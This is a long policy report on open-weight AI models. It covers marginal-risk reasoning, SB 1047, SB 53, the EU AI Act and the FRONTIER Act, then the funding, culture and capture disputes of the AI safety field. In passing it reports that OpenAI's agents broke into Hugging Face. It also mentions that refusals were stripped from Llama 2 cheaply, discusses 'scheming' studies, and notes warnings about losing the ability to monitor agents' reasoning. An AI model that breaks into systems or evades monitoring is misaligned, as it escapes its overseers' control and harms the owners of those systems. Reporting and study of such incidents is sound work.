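The framework has limits that its authors point out. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers. It also puts the burden of proof on those who see a danger, which is reasonable for reversible decisions but harder to defend when nobody can recall the model.

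### When small increases compound

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues (2026) raises another objection, that many releases can each add little risk and still add a lot together. This can happen because each public model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one.

If each of ten successive open releases raised the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous level, the risk after the tenth would be about 1.63 times the original (1.05^10).

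| Hypothetical release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

If ten successive releases each add no more than 10% to the risk, a reviewer who rejects only releases that add more than 10% would approve all ten, even though the combined increase could be much larger. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in 2019, when the last stage of its GPT-2 release looked harmless compared with the stage before it.

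The objection does not show that real risks grow this way. Defences may improve between releases, and if they cut the risk by 5% each time, the total barely changes. Some new models may add no risk. If a comparable open model would appear within weeks anyway, one developer's decision makes little difference, even though the developers' combined decisions have made a large difference. In that case, it is better to ask what decision one would want the whole field to make, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, than to compare a model with the latest release.

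To answer the objection, the framework first needs a fixed starting point. Reviewers could compare each new model with the tools available in a chosen year, as well as with its immediate predecessor. They would also need to set a limit on the total increase, because somebody still has to decide whether 63% is acceptable. That depends heavily on the original level of risk, since a 63% increase is trivial if the chance of a pandemic was one in a billion, but not if it was 1%.

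Closed developers have begun to report both the absolute risk from their models and the risk those models add given that other companies' models exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for estimating both. However, developers can also change fixed limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rewrote its threshold for new types of weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers only AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old threshold but not the new one.

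Tse and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what should trigger retesting of a model, since fine-tuning after release can make it more dangerous. They also recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. That is sensible, but an open-weight developer that always stays six months behind the best closed models would never qualify for that testing, however dangerous those closed models became.

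Measurement may be the hardest part to fix. Active Site's pooled analysis gave a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of 162%, so it could not distinguish a 63% rise from no change. A trial of the same design would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to detect a single 5% relative increase in the 6.6% success rate of its internet-only group. Reviewers who want to notice small increases will have to infer them from measures that are easier to collect, such as scores on knowledge tests or progress through the steps of a task, but these have so far been poor predictors of who succeeds in a laboratory.

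## Laws on powerful models and their treatment of open weights

Lawmakers began proposing rules before better measurements were available. In February 2024, the same month that Kapoor and Bommasani published their framework, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for catastrophes involving their most powerful models. Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape it and campaigned for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The bill failed, but later American proposals kept much of its structure and usually dropped the parts that open-weight developers had opposed.

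### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of California's SB 1047 that the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions if somebody spent at least $10 million on the changes.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required the developer, before training began, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or substantially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would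 also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

California's attorney general could sue a developer whose violation killed or injured people, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

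### The clauses that worried open-model developers

None of these duties applied only to open models, but Meta argued that the bill would deter open release because a developer could be liable for what others did with its model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised similar concerns in a joint letter to legislators, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Their complaints concerned a few clauses, most of which legislators changed.

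| Earlier clause | Objection | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | As training became cheaper, the bill would reach small open models | Training must also cost more than $100 million |
| Developer must be able to shut down the model and its copies | Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy | Applies only to copies that the developer controls |
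| Developer remains responsible for modified versions, however great the changes | Developers cannot foresee what other people will do | Anyone who spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning becomes responsible for the result |
| Developer must give "reasonable assurance" of safety, under penalty of perjury | An honest mistake could become a crime | "Reasonable care" instead, with no perjury clause |

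*SB 1047*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, shows how broad the first of these clauses was. The shutdown clause attracted the most attention. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. By then legislators had limited the requirement to models that companies "directly control", in the words of the *Los Angeles Times*' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

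The clause on modified copies is a more serious concern. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than the bill's $10 million threshold, as the $200 "Spicy" copy of Llama 2 had shown. If someone else had done this to a model covered by SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible, and a court might have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

In its defence, the developer could have pointed out that it had kept hazardous material out of the training data, or that it had tested versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. But no court had ruled on what reasonable care meant for a downloadable model, and a cautious company might have kept its weights private until one did.

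The claim that SB 1047 would have ended open release was still an exaggeration. A common estimate of training operations multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model when the bill passed, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

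That is a little over a third of the bill's threshold. The dispute was really about the next generation of models.

### The governor's veto

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before it reached the Assembly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Future of Life Institute supported it, as did Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for many of the final amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

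California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to consider whether someone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He did not give open release as a reason, though the campaign by open-model supporters may still have influenced him.

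Newsom had a point about thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. By the estimate used above, its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, one-thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. Newsom's other reason for the veto applies less well to open weights. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about how people use a model are hard to enforce. They are even harder to enforce on somebody who runs a private copy. Wiener told KQED that the bill dealt with harms people were already trying to cause, such as shutting down the electricity grid, and that the question was whether to let AI make those harms easier to cause.

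### The federal advice to wait

In July 2024, two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, published a report on open weights. President Biden had requested it in an executive order the previous autumn. The NTIA concluded that the evidence at that time did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be justified.

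The agency had received more than 300 comments. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter in which civil-society groups and academics urged the Commerce Secretary to protect openness. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Kapoor and Bommasani, asked the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk. Commenters most worried about catastrophic misuse emphasised that nobody can recall published weights, and wanted developers to test models before release.

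As a compromise, the report recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with warning signs chosen beforehand, and restrict access if those signs appeared. This approach answers the complaint that regulators were acting on speculation, but it depends on officials noticing the danger before a developer publishes the weights.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The NTIA's report was never binding, but its main advice became the federal position by default, because no administration has restricted the release of weights by American developers.

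### The EU's partial exemption

The European Union enacted its AI Act after a dispute much like California's. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, while the French developer Mistral, backed by its government, lobbied for lighter rules. In 2023, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Open Future and others asked for obligations that open projects could realistically meet.

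The Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both requirements if they publish the weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly, so a licence like Llama 2's, which excludes the largest companies, does not qualify.

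The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure, and the Commission can designate less demanding models as well. Llama 3.1 at its largest size therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, while the model underneath DeepSeek R1 is below both. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

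- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold;
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

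A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that, for open weights, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral committed to the Code. Meta refused to sign it but still has to obey the Act.

The Commission may also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, this can only stop the developer from distributing further copies.

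### Transparency in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on a new law. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it.

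SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but contains no shutdown requirement, no liability for modified copies and no ban on risky releases. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The same requirements apply to open-weight and closed developers. The framework must explain how the developer protects its weights, but this covers only unreleased weights, so the developer can still publish them whenever it chooses.

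New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The bill banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have covered open releases for the same reason as SB 1047. Encode supported the bill, while much of the technology industry opposed it, and an industry-funded political group later spent heavily against Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

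Illinois passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A Utah bill would have required public safety plans, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Open-weight developers found these laws far easier to accept than SB 1047, but the laws cannot prevent any developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could publish a framework with weak limits, follow it, and release a model's weights even if the model alarmed every outside expert. The public would at least learn the developer's reasoning, and the developer could be fined for a false statement.

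### From the Action Plan to the White House framework

Federal policy under Trump began with strong support for open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and the administration hoped that American open models would become a worldwide standard. The plan left release decisions to developers and imposed no duties on developers of open models. Its practical measures included better access to computing power for researchers. The AI Now Institute and other groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", but they objected mainly to the industry's influence over policy.

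In early June 2026 Trump signed an order to set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release. The resulting framework gives the government 30 days to review a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once a developer has released them.

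Open-weight developers therefore have no part in the framework. On 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open models, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September, so outsiders cannot check the exact wording.

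The exclusion is odd if the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities in time, because nobody can undo an open release. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The administration may have thought that developers of closed models were more likely to cooperate.

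In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a separate pledge to monitor their models' abilities and work with an independent evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the pledge signalled there would be no government regulation for now. Meta and Nvidia have released open-weight models, so the pledge covers some companies that the framework leaves out, but it is also voluntary.

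### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would write much of SB 53 into federal law and add powers that California lacks. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties, and developers at the higher levels would also have to meet the lower ones.

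| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed verifier judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

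The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly counts publishing the weights of an existing model as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. In that case, a company that first sold access to its model and later released the weights would have to publish a second report. The text is less clear about small companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model. It counts the computing operations used in the original training, so these companies might qualify as frontier developers even if they contributed very little themselves.

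The bill also partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk that accumulate from release to release. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not use this exclusion merely because a rival's open model gave the same dangerous answers. The developer might still rely on another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available".

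The most important clause for open weights would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

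An emergency order could stop a planned open release. If the weights were already public, the order would also apply to modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. That last group might include a website that hosted the files for the developer, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the model a week earlier and was working alone.

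Safety organisations mostly welcomed the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than an earlier draft, though with important issues remaining, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced. Both statements appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Public Knowledge, a group that promotes open access to technology, had opposed the draft but endorsed the revised bill, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic and asked for "critical changes".

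Much of the criticism concerned a clause that would stop states from imposing similar duties on developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, feared that nobody would enforce the law if the responsible federal official had no interest in doing so. The bill lets state attorneys general sue over violations, but only after they join a scheme run by that same official.

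Mowshowitz also describes an early critic who accepted that the bill would not kill open source, but worried that a regulator could move the thresholds. The bill only lets regulators raise them, which would exempt more models. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but thinks this is a flaw, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. King's complaint is stronger than the early critic's, but the change he wants would give open-model developers a real reason to worry.

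The bill went to two House committees in July, and no vote has followed. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill still pending then will have to be reintroduced.

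### Can a law stop dangerous releases but spare open ones?

Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone post any open model on Hugging Face, whatever the government decides. If the law is meant to stop dangerous releases, this almost follows logically, because a developer with a dangerous model could escape a law that exempted open release by publishing the weights.

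None of the laws described here is a counterexample. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not restrict open release, but they cannot stop a closed release either. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could have stopped both. The EU's exemption for open models ends at the level of risk where the Commission might want to intervene. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill of July 2026 that would require companies to be able to shut down their services, excludes open-weight models because nobody could meet that requirement for them.

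However, Mowshowitz's version goes too far if "deal with" includes everything that reduces catastrophic risk. A government can make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, or pay for software repairs in hospitals. Such measures reduce the harm from both open and closed models without giving the government power over releases. Whether they are enough depends on how capable the models become.

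A law can also give the government power to stop open releases without banning them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers publish weights without permission and require the government to justify any interruption. Supporters of open models can reasonably reply that the same power would affect open and closed models differently. The Commerce Secretary could let a closed model go on sale and suspend it later if signs of danger appeared. With an open model, the Secretary would have to act before release, relying on tests that have so far been poor at predicting real harm. A cautious official would therefore block open models more often than closed ones, even if the law did not distinguish between them.

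National borders limit all of these laws. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the White House framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are both open models from Chinese companies. Even an American law with compulsory powers could not stop Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, from posting the weights in China, though it could punish Meta for publishing a dangerous model and perhaps make American websites remove a Chinese one.

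## How safety organisations are paid, staffed and criticised

The organisations that argued over these laws belong to a small field. Much of its money comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum about the movement, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, such as testing models, and 500 did other work, such as policy research and campaigning.

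### Staff and organisations

The post counts 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time staff and 49 non-technical ones with 500. Not all of them are safety organisations in the strict sense, because the lists include safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and research groups at universities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear on both lists. The founding dates show how quickly the number has grown:

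| Year | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 | 5 | 6 |
| 2020 | 16 | 19 |
| 2022 | 39 | 25 |
| 2025 | 66 | 45 |

The last row is slightly lower than the post's totals because the post's lists and summary don't quite match. Staff numbers are available only for 2022 and 2025. In 2022 there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Since 2010, technical staff have grown by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, according to the post.

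More than half of the active technical safety groups have five people or fewer. The UK AI Security Institute has the largest technical team, with 50 people, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31.

These numbers are rough. The post's author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then estimated their safety staff from their websites. Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The post listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who worked there said it had about 18. It listed 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, where an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the most advanced AI. The post also misses many Chinese groups, and academics who study safety without using the label.

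The lists contain few organisations that have closed or changed their purpose, which makes past growth look faster than it was. For example, they leave out Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research until it moved most of its staff to a new company in 2023.

A more thorough count may follow, as MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, paid a contractor in spring 2026 to estimate the staff and spending of every organisation in the field, and planned to publish the results later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) explain why this is hard. Some people hold senior positions at several organisations at once, often because they helped fund those organisations, so it is easy to count these people twice. The 2025 post lists 10 staff for China's AI Safety and Development Association, but the notes list none because it is a network of existing institutions.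 The contractor was also surprised to find that DeepSeek and xAI, which have both released open-weight models, had practically no safety teams.

Many people want to join. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. MATS says 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety.

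### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The table gives rough estimates of what five funders spend on AI safety, based on public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker for Tuna, Moskovitz and some other donors | $400 million | $1 billion |
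| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's grant programme | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |

Including half a dozen smaller funders, the total for 2025 was about $550 million, and Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70%. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, the total will more than triple and Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half. Some grants pass through two funders and may be counted twice.

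The Future of Life Institute depends less on these donors. It had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, after a gift of cryptocurrency, so it can hire staff and make grants without raising money each year. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and their American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but a new government can change their priorities.

Some evaluators sell their services. A company such as Gray Swan can charge a developer for attacking its model before release, just as accountants charge the companies they audit. The developer gets an outside expert opinion, but it can choose a gentler tester next time. A charity that tests models with donors' money avoids this problem.

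Much of the new money will come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, some of which is likely to go to safety organisations. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argued that the field should support a wider range of people and approaches before these new donors arrive.

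Budgets vary enormously with the kind of organisation. Three examples come from the contractor's notes and the comments below them:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, has 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year.
- Ought, the research nonprofit, spent about $10 million in its whole existence. It later got back about $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit, the company that took over its staff and technology.
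- Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $3 billion in two years. It has an estimated 50 employees and has published little more than a 217-word statement of its aims.

### Lobbying arms and political committees

Many American charities set up a separate "social welfare" organisation because the law restricts their own political activity. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from tax, but the charity may not support candidates and can spend only a limited share of its money on lobbying. Gifts to a social welfare organisation are not deductible, but it can lobby without limit and take some part in elections. A charity may help to pay for that lobbying, within its own lobbying limit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, is an organisation of this kind.

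Election spending usually goes through a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. A super PAC must disclose its donors, but when a donor is a social welfare organisation, which generally does not have to disclose its own donors, the public may not learn who originally provided the money.

Two such networks now oppose each other over AI. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder. It wants light national rules in place of state laws, and it spent heavily against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI regulation. Carson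 also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's social welfare organisation in early 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own that summer.

The threat of such spending can influence politicians even when nobody spends anything. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Democrats' progressive caucus, said that many consultants were telling politicians to avoid the subject of AI so that a super PAC would not spend millions against them.

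The two networks do not split simply into supporters and opponents of open release. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 partly in the name of open models, while Brockman's company sells access to closed ones, but both have an interest in fewer rules. Public First's best-known corporate donor also sells a closed model, which makes it easy for opponents to describe the whole safety movement as a business strategy.

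### Few funders and close ties

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, its opinions can shape what everyone else works on. Organisations are also vulnerable if a donor fails. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a fund that gave large sums to AI safety groups, and the fund dissolved later that year when FTX went bankrupt.

In its November 2026 newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the field's only funders, and that researchers avoid criticising the company because they fear for their grants and careers. The first claim is currently wrong, since Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. But Moskovitz, Tallinn and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures invested in Anthropic in 2021, so several of the largest donors have had a financial interest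 in its success. The Center's complaint may become more accurate as Anthropic's founders give their shares away.

Personal connections are just as close. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's testing centre. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in San Francisco and Berkeley have friends or partners at the companies they study.

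Much of this is hard to avoid, because hardly anyone took the field seriously until recently and the people who know most about leading models are those who have built them. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Transformer is in a similar position, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it disclosed in the same article. Publishing the criticism counts in its favour, but one article cannot show what criticism other recipients of Coefficient Giving's money have withheld.

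### A narrow research culture

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field produces and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They argue that these activities have joined several overlapping groups into a single community, whose moral convictions and factual claims reinforce one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and then learn about safety from papers on the community's own forums. Members take the community's ideas with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

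This explains how a mistaken belief could survive, but not which beliefs are mistaken. Scientists in other fields also train their successors and read one another's work, but they get more scrutiny from outside. Safety researchers often publish on LessWrong or a related forum where existing members decide whom to admit. In 2023 David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why they did not use ordinary academic channels. They answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy.

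Critics cite interpretability research as an example. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety considers one popular branch of the field misguided and attributes its popularity to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In both cases, they argued, a close-knit group was too quick to see what it hoped or feared to find.

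The field has some good answers to its critics. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Opinion in the field can change, since the sharpest criticism of the scheming studies came from people who take the risk seriously, and Google DeepMind has cut back some of its interpretability work. Members also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts who were asked for their own views, without deferring to anyone else, and their answers differed more than the interviewer had expected. But all 17 already worked in the field, so they could disagree about strategy and still share an assumption that none of them questions.

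Research inside companies has a different weakness, which is that the company can influence what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about appearances. Another former researcher said OpenAI required much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. An independent organisation that publishes quickly on a forum may be careless, but it can publish bad news without a company's approval.

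### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Get the White House Off Its Back* reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Applied to open weights, the charge is that companies selling closed models exaggerate the dangers of free competitors, and that safety organisations help them, knowingly or not.

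Many people who dislike Sacks share part of this view. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that some of the industry's critics also think frightening claims make AI companies look more valuable and help them influence the rules. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI called for tests and regulation while preparing to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had wanted regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

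The record on open weights does not fit well with the charge that closed developers are trying to suppress open competitors by law. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the American bill most likely to discourage open release, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support. None of the laws that did pass sets stricter duties for open developers than for closed ones, so any such plan has so far failed.

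Companies that sell closed models could still benefit without any new law. A hospital that has heard alarming things about open models, for example, may buy a closed service instead. Companies can also shape rules that have little to do with openness. In September 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, and critics objected that it would override important parts of state safety law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that national rules should replace state ones only where the national rules are stronger, and promised to revise the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft fell well short of that standard.

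Safety organisations and their allies do not oppose every open release either. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it would publish the weights, Transformer argued that this made sense because a model at that level posed few risks. It expected models with dangerous hacking abilities within about six months, and thought that nobody, including the Chinese government, would want those to circulate freely. Anyone who only wanted to protect closed developers would be unlikely to have defended the release of one of their strongest competitors.

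A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Whether an open model helps people make a biological weapon depends on the model. Knowing who gains from the claim is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it can't settle whether the claim is true.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff from METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

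In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces several of their posts.

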